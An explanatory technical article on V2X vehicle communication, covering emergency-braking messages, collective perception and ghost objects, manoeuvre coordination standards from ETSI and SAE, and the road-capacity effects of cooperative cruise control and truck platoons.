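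### Braking for a car that the driver cannot see

A car, a van and a second car are driving in that order on a motorway at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The driver of the second car can't see past the van. The first car brakes hard. The van's driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, and until the van's brake lights come on, the driver behind has no sign of danger. In that time the second car travels 30 × 1.5 = 45 meters.

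If the first and third cars have V2X, the third does not have to wait for the van. When the first car brakes at 6 m/s², its speed changes by 0.5 m/s in 0.08 seconds, so one of its next two checks triggers a CAM. The car must generate the message in less than 50 milliseconds, and the radio adds a few more on a quiet channel. The message typically arrives after about a tenth of a second, during which the third car travels 3 meters. Even with unlucky timing, it takes less than a quarter of a second unless the radio loses it or congestion control delays it.

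The third driver also needs 1.5 seconds to react. Without the message, the third car travels 90 meters in the 3 seconds between the first car braking and its own braking. The message cuts this delay to 1.6 seconds and the distance to 48 meters. That is 42 meters shorter, more than half of the 75 meters the car needs to stop at 6 m/s². An automated car reacts faster than a person, but without V2X it may still have to wait for the van to slow down. The first car can't send the message if it has no V2X, which is the case 99 times out of 100 at a penetration rate of 1%.

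Braking hard for a false alarm could cause a crash from behind, so the third car's software has to make several checks before it acts:

1. **Is the sender genuine?** A valid digital signature shows that an authorized device sent the message, though not that its data are correct.
2. **Are the data recent?** In half a second, a car at this speed moves 15 meters.
3. **Is the sender ahead in the same lane?** Lanes are about 3.5 meters wide, so an error of 2 meters can place a car in the wrong one. Elevation helps to distinguish a car on a bridge from one on the road below.
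4. **Is it braking hard?** The acceleration field separates an emergency stop from a touch on the pedal. Waiting for a second message to confirm it costs about 3 meters.
5. **How strong should the response be?** If the van has not yet slowed and another vehicle is close behind, the software can alert the driver or ease off first, and brake fully when it has more evidence.

ETSI leaves all of these checks except the signature check to the carmaker. Its receiving procedure decodes the message and passes the data on, but checking the content is optional. Two cars from different makers can respond differently to the same message even though both comply with the standard.

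### Where the data go wrong

Satellite positioning can be accurate to centimeters with correction data, but tall buildings reflect the signals and tunnels block them, as Zhang and colleagues note. A vehicle gives its estimated position error as an ellipse, which ETSI defines at 95% confidence. Even if every manufacturer calculates the ellipse correctly, about ten of 200 vehicles in range will be outside theirs at any moment.

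If the sender's clock is wrong by 100 milliseconds, the receiver misplaces a car at 30 m/s by 3 meters, even if the measured position was perfect. Under the CAM standard, clock synchronization should be "acceptable", but the standard gives no figure. A separate ETSI standard, *Position and Time management (PoTi)* (2020), covers time management. The CAM standard also allows almost 33 seconds between measuring the position and generating the message. A van at 50 km/h would travel 455 meters in that time. The limit only prevents confusion when the time stamp restarts, so receivers need a much stricter limit of their own.

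**Signal data.** A SPaT message can be out of date when it reaches the car. Vogt describes a protocol from the makers of traffic control equipment in which data from the signal controller reach the roadside unit through a traffic management center, not directly. The message gives the clock time of the signal change, so a short delay does not shift it, but the controller may have changed its plan in the meantime. The MAP message can also be outdated. If road works move a lane and nobody updates the message, a car may read the timing for the wrong signal. The American format has a field for the date when somebody last checked the map, but it is optional free text.

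Two carmakers can interpret the same message differently. An example is the American field that reports pedestrians and cyclists in the car's path. A roadside unit sets it to "true" if it detects anyone, and to "false" only if it is highly certain that nobody is there. Otherwise it leaves the field out, so a junction without suitable detectors never sends it. If a carmaker's software treats the missing field as "false", the car will turn left on the assumption that no cyclist is in its path.

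## Sharing what each vehicle's sensors see

A cyclist without a radio cannot broadcast her presence, and many junctions have no detectors that could report her. At the junction in the first example, however, the van's side camera may have her in view. Through collective perception, vehicles and roadside units broadcast the objects their sensors have detected, so that others can react to road users they cannot see.

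### From the van's camera to the car

The cyclist's position reaches the car in seven steps:

1. The van's software finds her in the camera images and follows her from frame to frame. It estimates her position and speed, and how uncertain both are.
2. It decides whether to include her in the next message.
3. It encodes her position as a distance east and north of the center of the van's front edge, and adds the time of the measurement.
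4. The van's radio broadcasts the signed message.
5. The car's software adds this distance to the van's own position, which is in the same message, and uses the cyclist's speed to estimate where she is now.
6. It compares the result with the objects it already knows about, to decide whether she is one of them.
7. If she is, it fuses the two estimates into one. If not, it adds a new object.

The European standard, ETSI's *Collective Perception Service* (2023), specifies steps 2 to 4. As with awareness messages, it leaves the use of the received data to carmakers, who design their own alignment, matching and fusion. Errors also add up across the steps. If the van's heading is wrong by 2 degrees, the calculated position of a cyclist 30 meters away will be off by about a meter, even if the camera measured her position relative to the van perfectly.

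### Which objects a vehicle reports

ETSI's collective perception message (CPM) must include an identifier, a position and a measurement time for each object. Speed, size and type are optional. If the sending vehicle's software cannot determine the type with certainty, it can list several possible types with percentages, such as 70% cyclist and 30% pedestrian.

A vehicle has an opportunity to send a CPM at intervals of between 100 milliseconds and one second. The rules for including an object depend on its type:

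- The sender includes a vehicle or motorcyclist when it first detects one. It does so again when the object's position, speed or direction has changed by as much as triggers a vehicle's own awareness messages, or when a second has passed.
- The sender also includes pedestrians, cyclists and animals when it first detects them. Once any of them has gone unreported for half a second, the next message should include them all.

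A cyclist riding at 5 m/s travels about 2.5 meters in the half second between reports. The rules for reporting her don't trigger an earlier report when she changes speed or direction, so if she swerves, the van may not report it until the half second is over.

Objects must also pass a quality threshold. The sender rates each object from 0 to 15 on how reliably its sensors have detected it, the detector's confidence, and how long it has tracked the object. The weighted average of these ratings must exceed 3. With the recommended equal weights, a first successful detection gets 15 for reliability and so averages at least 15/3 = 5, however low the detector's confidence. The van can therefore immediately report a child who steps into the road, but it can also report a reflection that looks like a child for a single frame.

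A Collective Perception Message (CPM) can also describe the area that the sender's sensors cover. The receiver draws lines from a sensor past the edges of each reported object and treats the area behind the object as hidden. It can then distinguish a lane that the sensors found empty from one they could not see. The receiver still has to remember objects from earlier messages, because the inclusion rules leave many objects out of each message.

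The American counterpart is the sensor data sharing message. SAE International's *V2X Sensor-Sharing for Cooperative and Automated Driving* (2022), known as J3224, defines it for vehicles and roadside units. The message includes all detected objects, according to *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can improve* (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2026). The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) is using the format in research on warning vehicles about hidden pedestrians at junctions with traffic lights. SAE International's *Cooperative Perception Concept of Operations* (2025) adds bicycles and pedestrians as participants and classifies applications by the type and accuracy of the data they need.

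Neumann (2024), in *UPER bit incompatibility of different ANS.1 Compilers*, reported that the industry did not yet consider the European standard mature enough for production cars and that a revision was under way. Neumann focused on a more basic problem: the compilers that turn the published definitions into encoding software could produce incompatible bits. Six months later, ETSI's *Collective Perception Service (CPS); Interoperability tests specification* (2024) specified tests of whether different products work together.

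### Why it helps while few vehicles have radios

Suppose n vehicles can see a pedestrian who has no radio, and each has probability p of being able to report her, independently of the others. The probability that none of them can report her is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one can is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share that can report (p) | 1 vehicle with a view | 5 vehicles | 10 vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
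| 1% | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 30% | 83% | 97% |

At p = 10%, there is a 41% chance that at least one of five vehicles reports the pedestrian. Awareness messages would not reveal her, because she cannot send any. The car that might hit her also needs a receiver, so the chance that a random car receives a report is 10% × 41% = 4.1%. This is still about four times the 1% chance that two random vehicles can exchange awareness messages.

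The formula leaves out several things:

- A radio alone is not enough. The vehicle also needs suitable sensors and software, so p is lower than the penetration rate.
- Sensors miss objects and radios lose messages. If a suitable vehicle detects the pedestrian 80% of the time and 90% of its messages arrive, p falls from 10% to 7.2% and the result for five vehicles from 41% to 31%.
- Equipment clusters. If the five vehicles are trucks from one fleet, either all of them can report or none can, and the chance drops back to 10%.
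- The number of vehicles with a view varies. On an empty road at night, n may be zero.

A roadside unit with a camera avoids most of this, because it can report the pedestrian to every equipped car at that junction.

### When received data create vehicles that do not exist

Mohammadisarab and colleagues simulated how vehicles match and fuse received objects with their own, including the errors, whereas many studies of collective perception simply add the received objects and assume that duplicates disappear. They modeled a 5-kilometer highway with two lanes in each direction and 60 vehicles per kilometer. Half of the vehicles could send and receive, and each of these used LTE-V2X to broadcast all the objects it detected, ten times a second. All had sensors with a range of 200 meters, and other vehicles could block their view. The results come from more than 1,000 ten-second runs.

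The study compared six scenarios. Two used only on-board sensors, one with measurement errors and one without. The other four also used received data. The first of these had no errors, the second added sensor noise, the third added lost messages, and the fourth added satellite positioning errors with a standard deviation of 2 meters. The study tested two levels of sensor noise, with typical position errors of 10 centimeters and 5 meters at a distance of 100 meters.

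An object counted as correctly perceived if its position after fusion was within 5 meters of the truth:

| Data used by the car | No sensor noise | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-board sensors, objects within 50 m | 71% | about 71% | 50% |
| On-board sensors and received data | 98% | 98% | about 75% |

Without errors, the 98% held at every distance up to 500 meters. Because 3.4 vehicles on average reported the same object, lost messages made little difference except at long range, where they lowered the figure by about 8%. Positioning errors lowered it by about 3% more. These numbers allow a rough check of the formula above. If half of all vehicles can report objects and 3.4 report the same one, about seven have a view of it, and the formula gives 1 − 0.5⁷, or 99%. The simulated figure is slightly lower, presumably because some vehicles were visible to far fewer than seven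 others.

The received data reduced the number of missed vehicles in every scenario, but once positions were inaccurate, it also produced ghost vehicles, which did not exist. With low sensor noise, the 2-meter positioning error alone added about one ghost in each 50-meter band of distance from the car. With high noise, there were about four. Such a band contains only about six real vehicles, counting those ahead and behind, if the traffic density covers both directions. A ghost in the car's own lane could make it brake unnecessarily, though one on the opposite carriageway may be harmless.

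The study made some favorable assumptions, but it also made harsh ones. It aligned all data perfectly in time and coordinates, and its 5-meter tolerance is wider than a lane, so a vehicle placed in the wrong lane could count as correct. However, the high noise level would be extreme for a lidar, and the fusion did not track objects over time, which could have let it discard ghosts that soon vanish.

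### How one cyclist becomes two

Ghosts arise in the matching step. Suppose the van and a bus both report the cyclist, each with a positioning error of 2 meters. The two reports will typically lie about √(2² + 2²) = 2.8 meters apart in each direction. If the car's software only matches reports within 2 meters, it will often record two cyclists. If it matches everything within 5 meters, it may merge two people riding side by side into one. Better positioning eases this trade-off, and Zhang and colleagues note that cooperative systems typically combine satellite and inertial data with positions from lidar mapping.

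The identifiers in the messages do not help match objects reported by different senders, because each sender picks its own identifiers at random. When a sender changes its digital pseudonym for privacy, it also renumbers all its objects and reports them as new, so the receiving car's software may briefly keep both versions of each object. A vehicle with a radio can also appear twice, once through its own awareness messages and once through another sender's camera.

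Delay does less harm if the time stamps are right. If a car is traveling at 50 km/h, a report that is 0.3 seconds old places it about 4 meters behind its present position, but the receiver can correct for this using the reported speed. Even if the car has been braking at 6 m/s² since the measurement, the corrected position is off by only 0.27 meters. This error grows to 3 meters after one second without an update. As with awareness messages, clock errors are harder to handle because the receiver does not know about them.

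### When several reports have one source

Fusion normally makes an estimate more precise. A simple method weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard error). If the standard error of the cyclist's position is 1 meter in the car's own estimate and 2 meters in the van's, the weights are 1 and 1/4, and the combined estimate has a standard error of √(1 / (1 + 1/4)) = 0.89 meters.

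This calculation assumes that the errors are independent. Combining four independent reports, each with an error of 2 meters, would give a result with an error of 1 meter. If three vehicles have merely repeated the van's report, the error is still 2 meters, but the car's software calculates it as 1 meter. Worse, if the van's camera mistook a signpost for a cyclist, the software treats that one mistake as four independent detections.

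*Semantic and Task-Oriented V2X Communications* (Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and colleagues, 2026) points out that current standards let a vehicle include only information it has collected itself, to keep errors from spreading. But a vehicle can still pass on received data indirectly. A bus that has only faintly detected an object may combine its own data with the van's report, then broadcast the result as its own object. ETSI's list of sensor types includes "itssAggregation", which appears to mark data combined from several stations, but senders don't have to state which sensors contributed to an object.

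Mohammadisarab and colleagues therefore used covariance intersection, a method for combining estimates whose errors may be related in unknown ways. It also averages inverse variances, but with weights that add up to one. Four reports that each have an error of 2 meters then give a result with an error of 2 meters. This is appropriate if the reports are copies, but four independent reports could have reduced the error to 1 meter. The method also addresses only precision, so the receiver needs another way to judge whether the object exists.

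### Leaving out what nobody needs

Lusvarghi and colleagues assume that a CPM takes 121 bytes plus 52 for each object it reports. A CPM that reports 30 objects is 1,681 bytes, more than eight times the size of a basic awareness message, so it fills the shared channel much faster.

ETSI describes optional methods for ranking objects by their value of information, so that a sender can omit the least valuable. In one method, an object's value falls each time another vehicle reports it. In *Accuracy and relevance*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested two formulas that ranked objects more accurately than the current message rules when sensors were noisy.

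Omitting duplicates is risky because the sender has to assume that everyone else received the earlier report. If a bus has already reported the cyclist, the van may leave her out even though a building blocked the bus's message to the car. Omitting duplicates also removes some of the protection against lost messages that proved valuable in the highway simulation.

Lusvarghi and colleagues go further and have each vehicle report only objects that could affect how at least one receiver drives. In their example, a vehicle at a junction detects six others but reports only the two that are approaching, because the other four are driving away. They simulated this on a grid of city streets, where vehicles also broadcast their own positions and planned paths on the same 10 MHz channel. They counted a vehicle as served if it received reports of at least 99% of the relevant objects within 100 meters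 that it could not see but others could.

When vehicles detected 30 objects on average, the method let the channel reliably serve 3.0 times as many vehicles as when they reported every object, and 2.8 times as many as when they omitted only duplicates. In the most favorable case, it could serve 4.1 times as many. With only ten relevant objects per vehicle, the average gap between messages from the same sender fell by up to 67%, to less than 263 milliseconds. The method made little difference when vehicles detected only ten objects each.

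These figures are upper limits, because the simulation assumed that every sender knows exactly what is relevant to every receiver. If the van's software wrongly predicts that the car will go straight, the van may leave out the cyclist whose path the car is about to cross. Lusvarghi and colleagues, three of whom work for Toyota, expect another nearby vehicle to report what the first leaves out. That is least likely early in adoption, when there may be no other equipped vehicle nearby, though the channel then also has enough room for vehicles to report everything they detect.

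### Object lists, features and raw data

The European and American messages both contain lists of finished objects. Vehicles could instead share raw sensor data, or features, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes from the data before it decides what is there. The following example assumes a lidar with 100,000 points per sweep at 16 bytes each, a feature map of 100 × 100 cells with 64 two-byte numbers per cell, and a list of ten objects, all sent ten times a second without compression:

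| Shared data | Data rate | Can reveal an object that every vehicle missed on its own | Works across makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw lidar points | 128 Mbit/s | Yes | With precise alignment |
| Neural-network features | 102 Mbit/s | Yes | Only with matching or adapted networks |
| Object list | 0.05 Mbit/s | No | Yes, with an agreed format |

Suppose the van's camera shows only the cyclist's rear wheel and a bus's camera shows only her helmet. Each detector's confidence may be too low to report a cyclist, so both object lists leave her out. A network that receives both sets of raw data or features could combine them and detect her. Hu and colleagues report that in benchmarks under matched conditions, sharing features often improves perception over sharing objects. But lost messages and unsynchronized clocks can change which method works better. Researchers have also cut the data rate sharply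 by sending only the most informative parts of the feature map.

Features are hard to standardize because their meaning comes from training. For each patch of road, a network computes a list of numbers f, its features, and the next layer applies weights w to them to produce the output w · f. A second network could compute the same numbers in a different order, with its weights reordered to match. Its output would be identical, so training favors neither order. But if the first network receives the second one's features, it applies its weights to the wrong numbers. Real networks differ in far more than order, and even retraining the same design from a different random start can change what each number represents.

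The industry could agree on one neural network, but any improvement to it would then break compatibility with older cars. Makers could instead keep their own networks and translate between them. Translating directly among ten makers' networks takes 10 × 9 = 90 translators, while using a common format takes 20, one into it and one out of it for each maker. Hu and colleagues list a method that uses a common format, STAMP, which has an adapter and a "reverter". Makers would still have to agree on the format, and would probably have to retrain their translators whenever they retrained their networks.

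### Results from recorded traffic

Researchers can compare these methods on recordings from real roads, such as DAIR-V2X, V2V4Real and TUMTraf. In *Research Challenges and Progress in the End-to-End V2X Cooperative Autonomous Driving Competition*, Hao, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe a contest they organized using V2X-Seq, a set of recordings from vehicles and roadside units. More than 30 teams registered, and five were ranked. The contest had one track for detecting and tracking cars and another for planning a path for the next five seconds.

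SparseCoop, the winner of the detection track, shares a set of features for each object together with an explicit box that gives the object's position, size, speed and heading. This is a compromise between the two formats. A receiver with a different network could in principle use the box even if it could not interpret the features.

The planning winner, MAP, scored 44.5% higher than the organizers' baseline. Both used roadside data, and MAP's main innovation was better use of map information, so the gain does not measure the benefit of V2X. The test also compared planned paths with recorded ones, so no plan could influence what other road users did.

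The contest limited message sizes, but Hao and colleagues acknowledge that most current methods still assume an ideal channel or a fixed delay. The recordings were synchronized and calibrated, with the same sensor configuration throughout, whereas vehicles from different makers would share neither calibration nor sensors. The detection track covered only cars, so its results do not show how well shared data would reveal a cyclist behind a van.

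## Coordinating maneuvers and improving traffic flow

To act jointly, two automated cars have to exchange plans and agree on one, because even with perfect information about each other's positions, they can both wait or both go. A radio link can also let cars follow each other more closely, which could fit more traffic onto the same road.

### Four classes of cooperation

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Cooperative Driving Automation* (2025) provides the usual vocabulary, with four classes of cooperation:

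| Class | Content of the messages | Example at a motorway merge |
|---|---|---|
| A: status sharing | Present state | A van broadcasts its position and speed |
| B: intent sharing | Plans | The van broadcasts that it will stay in its lane at 25 m/s |
| C: agreement seeking | Requests, offers and answers | A car asks the van to make room, and the van accepts |
| D: prescriptive | Instructions | A roadside unit instructs the van to slow down |

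Awareness messages, hazard warnings and object lists belong to Class A. A turn signal is an old form of intent sharing, and a red light is a simple prescriptive message. ETSI's *Intelligent Transport Systems (ITS); Vehicular Communications; Manoeuvre Coordination Service (MCS); Pre-standardization study* (2024) reserves Class D for senders with special permission, such as the police. The receiving vehicle is still responsible for its own driving and can refuse a request if it gives a reason. SAE International's *Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) Feature* (2024) describes a merge that roadside equipment directs in this way, along with a procedure for testing it.

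Each class of cooperation in SAE's taxonomy supplements a vehicle that must already be able to drive without it, so the taxonomy does not imply that automated driving needs cooperation to be safe.

### A motorway merge, message by message

An automated car on an entry ramp needs to merge into a motorway lane where an automated van is approaching and has the right of way. Without cooperation, the car has to find a gap and may have to stop at the end of the ramp.

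SAE International's *Application Protocol and Requirements for Maneuver Sharing and Coordinating Service* (2023), known as J3186, defines messages for negotiating such maneuvers between vehicles. Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2026), in *When Cooperation Should End*, programmed a complete version for lane changes. Applied to the merge, it works like this:

1. Both vehicles broadcast their planned paths at least once a second.
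2. The car's software predicts a conflict that the van could resolve by braking gently. The car sends a request every 100 milliseconds, with identifiers for both vehicles and the maneuver, the start time and the intended finish.
3. If the van accepts, it sends a response every 100 milliseconds. If it declines, it promptly sends an ordinary message about its planned path, which counts as a refusal.
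4. The car confirms. The van then brakes at 2 m/s² for one second, holds its new speed, and reports that it is carrying out its part.
5. The car merges once the gap is large enough and the maneuver is safe. Its next ordinary message ends the agreement.

If the car no longer plans to merge, it keeps sending a cancellation until the van replies with an ordinary message. The van stops making room as soon as it receives the cancellation.

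The van slows by only 2 m/s. Five seconds after it starts braking, it is 9 meters farther back than it would have been, and after eight seconds it is 15 meters farther back. The request has to come early because a gentle maneuver opens a gap slowly.

In ETSI's design, the car broadcasts its current planned path and a requested path that it could drive if the van made room. In the basic version, the van accepts by changing its own broadcast plan, without sending a separate reply. An extended version adds explicit replies and lets the van start the exchange by offering an alternative path. Each path has a cost between −1, the best possible outcome for the vehicle, and 1, the greatest effort it would make for another road user. The van accepts if making room has a low cost.

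Larger groups are harder to coordinate. *V2X Misbehavior in Maneuver Sharing and Coordination Service* (Monteuuis, Petit and colleagues, 2022) explains that under the American protocol a single refusal ends the negotiation. If four vehicles each independently accepted 80% of requests, a request to all four would succeed 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

### When a message is lost

Repeating a message protects against most losses. *AutoMCM* (2021) gives the probability that at least one copy arrives as 1 − λⁿ, where λ is the loss rate and n is the number of copies. With ten copies sent in one second, this probability is 99.9% even if half of all messages are lost. However, the formula assumes that losses are independent, and a truck between the two vehicles can block all ten copies.

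In the protocol that Molina-Masegosa and colleagues programmed, the outcome then depends on which message is missing:

| Message that never arrives | Car on the ramp | Van |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Gives up after 1 second | Drives on as planned |
| Acceptance | Gives up after 1 second | Has not braked, and also gives up |
| Confirmation | Waits for a gap until the van's next ordinary message ends the attempt | Has not braked, and gives up |
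| Cancellation | Repeats it until a time limit | Keeps making room until it receives another message or reaches the time limit |

The time limit is three seconds after the intended finish, so a failed maneuver can occupy both vehicles for up to eight seconds.

Two vehicles can't both be certain that they have agreed on a maneuver, however many confirmations they exchange, because the sender of the last message cannot know whether it arrived. The maneuver therefore has to be safe even when only one vehicle treats it as agreed. This merge is safe because the van only makes room, and the car moves over only after the gap exists. The car could merge sooner if it started moving once the van agreed, but ETSI notes that starting early places much higher demands on everyone involved.

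*Membership-based Manoeuvre Negotiation in Autonomous and Safety-critical Vehicular Systems* (2019) revises a protocol in which permission to cross a junction expired after a set time, even if the vehicle had stopped halfway and still occupied the junction. The revised protocol adds an explicit message that releases the permission.

### How often coordination succeeds in simulation

*Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination* (Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues, 2025) tested how much it helps to know other vehicles' plans. The study simulated lane changes on a 5-kilometer highway with three lanes in each direction and traffic of 80% cars and 20% trucks. In the baseline, each vehicle's software assumed that its neighbors would keep their present speed. With intent sharing, it used their planned paths.

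| Traffic per lane | Prediction | Successful lane changes per vehicle per hour | Failed attempts per vehicle per hour | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 vehicles/km | Constant speed | 4.1 | 3.1 | 57% |
| 15 vehicles/km | Shared plans | 4.4 | 0.7 | 85% |
| 25 vehicles/km | Constant speed | 5.1 | 5.2 | 41% |
| 25 vehicles/km | Shared plans | 6.2 | 1.6 | 79% |

Most of the improvement comes from avoiding attempts that would have failed. The number of successful lane changes rose by only 7% in the lighter traffic and 22% in the denser traffic. The success rates were similar when a stationary vehicle blocked the right lane.

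These gains are close to an upper limit. The simulation represented shared plans by calculating the future paths of all vehicles up to 500 meters ahead with the same models that moved them. Real plans change, and nearly every vehicle in that stretch would need V2X. The gains would also be smaller compared with a modern prediction system than with the assumption of constant speed.

A car changing lanes can also ask a different vehicle to cooperate. In *Multi-Target Maneuver Coordinations* (2026), Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues let a car choose one partner from up to four vehicles in the target lane, though it still negotiated with only one at a time. If the nearest vehicle would have had to brake too hard, the car's software considered the next one back. The second vehicle was the partner in 20 to 30% of coordinations, the third in about 0.5%, and the fourth in none. Cars completed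 more coordinated lane changes at a similar success rate, and almost all of the increase came from adding the second candidate.

Cancellation had a smaller effect. It halved the time vehicles spent in unsuccessful coordinations, and they started about 20 to 30% more coordinations in medium and dense traffic. At most of those densities, the number of successful coordinations rose by only 5 to 7%, because many of the extra attempts were also cancelled.

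None of the three studies reports travel times or how many vehicles the road could carry, so they do not show whether a higher success rate reduces congestion. Toyota researchers co-wrote all three. Work outside simulation has begun with *Real-world implementation of maneuver coordination service for unsignalized intersections* (2025).

### What the standards leave open

The European specification for maneuver coordination, ETSI TS 103 561, has been in preparation for years. ETSI was already defining the service when *Infrastructure Support for Cooperative Maneuvers in Connected and Automated Driving*, by Correa, Alms and colleagues, proposed that roadside units take part. The specification was at draft version 0.0.9 in January 2025. A year later, *Vehicle-to-Vehicle Negotiation Via Manoeuvre Coordination Messages for Cooperative Cut-in Scenarios* (2026) still described the work as ongoing,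 as did the multi-target study in June 2026.

The American standard leaves important decisions to manufacturers. Intent sharing is optional, although it accounted for most of the difference in the simulations. SAE outlines cancellation but does not specify when a vehicle should cancel. Neither SAE nor ETSI specifies how a vehicle should choose its partner.

The two organizations also describe maneuvers differently. ETSI's study describes them only as paths over time. SAE also lets a vehicle request a box-shaped piece of road, defined by its position or by the vehicles around it. A van that can interpret only paths could not evaluate a request for the space behind a certain truck. China has a separate standard.

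Privacy rules can disrupt coordinated maneuvers. If a van changes its identifier to avoid tracking while it is making room for a car, the car loses track of it. ETSI suggests letting vehicles keep their identifiers until the maneuver ends, but a common rule for this is still needed.

In its study, ETSI also asks how two vehicles can verify that they have implemented the same maneuver in the same way, and suggests that the industry may have to agree on an implementation for each maneuver. Without such an agreement, a van could accept a request correctly and still open the gap later, or farther back, than the car expects.

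### Who gives way?

A protocol for coordinating maneuvers has to specify which vehicle has priority. ETSI's approach starts from existing traffic law. The vehicle with lower precedence must change its plan, while the other may help but is not required to. If their plans still conflict, both must fall back, typically by slowing down. Conflicts can persist even when both vehicles apply the law the same way, because one manufacturer's software may accept a smaller safety margin than another's.

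Traffic law doesn't always determine which vehicle goes first. For example, two cars on either side of an empty middle lane may have an equal right to move into it. In ETSI's example, the car that announces its plan first gets the lane. *MIND-CAVs* (Mondal, Feng and colleagues, 2026) assigns such decisions to a roadside server, where an AI model proposes an answer and fixed rules check that it is safe. Emergency vehicles have priority, followed by the vehicle that made the earliest request, with ties broken by vehicle identifier. If no answer arrives in time, the vehicle keeps its lane and slows down.

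In a simulation, a car crossed three lanes in 29 seconds with server coordination and 39 seconds without it. For a car that had to reach an exit, the times were almost the same (39.6 and 40.7 seconds). The simulation included only two vehicles, so it provides little evidence about priority on a busy road.

Rewarding the earliest request encourages software to ask for space the car may not need. Because each maker calculates ETSI's cost values with its own formula, a company could also make its cars exaggerate every inconvenience. A car could refuse every request while benefiting from others' help. Monteuuis and colleagues suggest flagging vehicles that repeatedly refuse within a short time, but a heavily loaded truck may have good reasons to refuse.

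A protocol could also enforce fairness over time by requiring each car to give way about as often as others give way to it. That would require a record of past behavior, which conflicts with changing identifiers to protect privacy. A simpler approach would limit how often a car may make requests and specify when it should accept those of others, such as when the delay to it would be at most two seconds. Regulators could test this before a car goes on sale, without tracking anyone. Buses may deserve different treatment because they carry more people, and *Cooperative Maneuver Coordination for Prioritization of Public Transport and Emergency Vehicles* (2026) examines such cases.

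Human drivers limit all of these schemes. If a van has a human driver, its V2X unit could accept a request the driver does not know about. ETSI therefore wants messages to indicate whether a person or a system is driving. A driver without V2X can also move into the gap the van opened for the car. The agreement then fails, the normal traffic rules apply, and the car has to look for another gap.

Maneuver coordination can also help drivers whose cars cannot exchange messages. In one of ETSI's examples, a roadside camera detects the turn signal of an unconnected car waiting to turn left. The roadside unit sends a request to an oncoming connected vehicle to slow down, and the waiting driver sees a gap and turns.

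### Following more closely with cooperative cruise control

Ordinary adaptive cruise control keeps a set gap by measuring the distance to the car ahead, usually with radar. The radar can detect braking only after the car ahead has begun to slow, and the following car then needs time to respond, so it has to brake harder. If each car brakes 10% harder than the one in front, braking of 1 m/s² at the head of a line becomes 2.6 m/s² at the eleventh car (1.1¹⁰). A line of cars is string stable if disturbances shrink as they travel backward.

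In a textbook model, radar alone can achieve this only if the time gap is at least twice the car's response lag, so a lag of 0.5 seconds requires a gap of at least one second.

Cooperative adaptive cruise control adds the leader's acceleration by radio. Ideally, the leader transmits the acceleration that its controller has just commanded, before its speed has changed. The follower can then start braking at almost the same time. In a common design, the follower smooths this command over the time gap h and uses radar to correct the remaining error. With identical cars and no radio delay, each car reduces a disturbance of angular frequency ω by the factor

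1 / √(1 + (hω)²).

This factor is below 1 for any gap. If the leader's speed rises and falls every ten seconds, ω is 0.63, and a gap of 0.6 seconds gives a factor of 0.94. After ten cars, the disturbance has fallen by about half. In practice, radio delays and differences between cars make very short gaps unstable. Standard awareness messages are also less than ideal because they contain the car's measured acceleration rather than its commanded acceleration.

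Road tests support the idea that communication between cars can smooth traffic. In 2014 Vicente Milanés, Steven Shladover and colleagues reported tests with four Infiniti cars in which the cooperative system followed at gaps as short as 0.6 seconds without amplifying disturbances, as the factory-fitted cruise control did. In 2019 George Gunter and colleagues reported that all seven cars they tested with commercial adaptive cruise control amplified disturbances.

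The system also needs a plan for when the radio fails. At 30 m/s, widening the gap from 0.6 to 1.4 seconds means increasing the distance from 18 to 42 meters. A follower driving 2 m/s slower than its leader takes 12 seconds to do this, and until then it has to rely on its own sensors alone at a distance chosen for driving with a working radio link.

### How much capacity shorter gaps could add

Each car in a lane takes up the time gap in front of it plus the time it needs to drive its own length, which is 5/30 = 0.17 seconds for a 5-meter car at 30 m/s. A lane can therefore carry 3,600 / (1.4 + 0.17), or about 2,300 cars an hour, with a gap of 1.4 seconds, and about 4,700 with a gap of 0.6 seconds.

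A mixed fleet gains much less than a fully equipped one. If a car can shorten its gap only when both it and the car ahead have the system, the share of short gaps is p², where p is the share of cars equipped. With half of the fleet equipped, a quarter of the gaps are short, the average gap is 1.2 seconds, and the lane carries about 2,630 cars an hour, 15% more than without the system.

Only the follower needs the automated controls, however. The leader could have a simple transmitter and a human driver:

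| Share of cars with cooperative cruise control | Capacity if other cars have no radio | Capacity if all other cars have a transmitter |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2,310 | 2,420 |
| 50% | 2,630 | 3,090 |
| 80% | 3,410 | 3,880 |
| 100% | 4,700 | 4,700 |

In a traffic simulation that Shladover, Dongyan Su and Xiao-Yun Lu published in 2012, ordinary adaptive cruise control barely changed road capacity, while the cooperative version raised it substantially once a moderate to high share of cars had it. When the other cars carried transmitters, the gains appeared at a lower share of cooperative cars.

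Grouping equipped cars also increases road capacity. If half the cars are equipped and mix freely with the rest, three lanes in one direction can carry about 7,900 cars an hour. If equipped cars have one lane to themselves, that lane carries 4,700 and the other two carry 4,600 between them, for a total of 9,300. But a reserved lane would be nearly empty in the early years, when other cars most need the space.

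These are upper limits for cars moving steadily in one lane. Motorways often jam at entry ramps, and a line of cars 18 meters apart leaves little room to merge. Cooperative cruise control would therefore need maneuver coordination to open gaps for merging cars.

### Platoons, traffic signals and stop-and-go waves

Trucks driving in a platoon save fuel because the short gaps between them reduce air resistance. In track tests that the American National Renewable Energy Laboratory reported in 2014, the lead truck saved up to 5.3% and the following truck up to 9.7%. Daimler nevertheless wound down its platooning work in 2019, saying that savings in real traffic were lower than expected, particularly when trucks became separated and had to accelerate to rejoin. ETSI's study leaves open whether its maneuver service should also cover forming and dissolving platoons.

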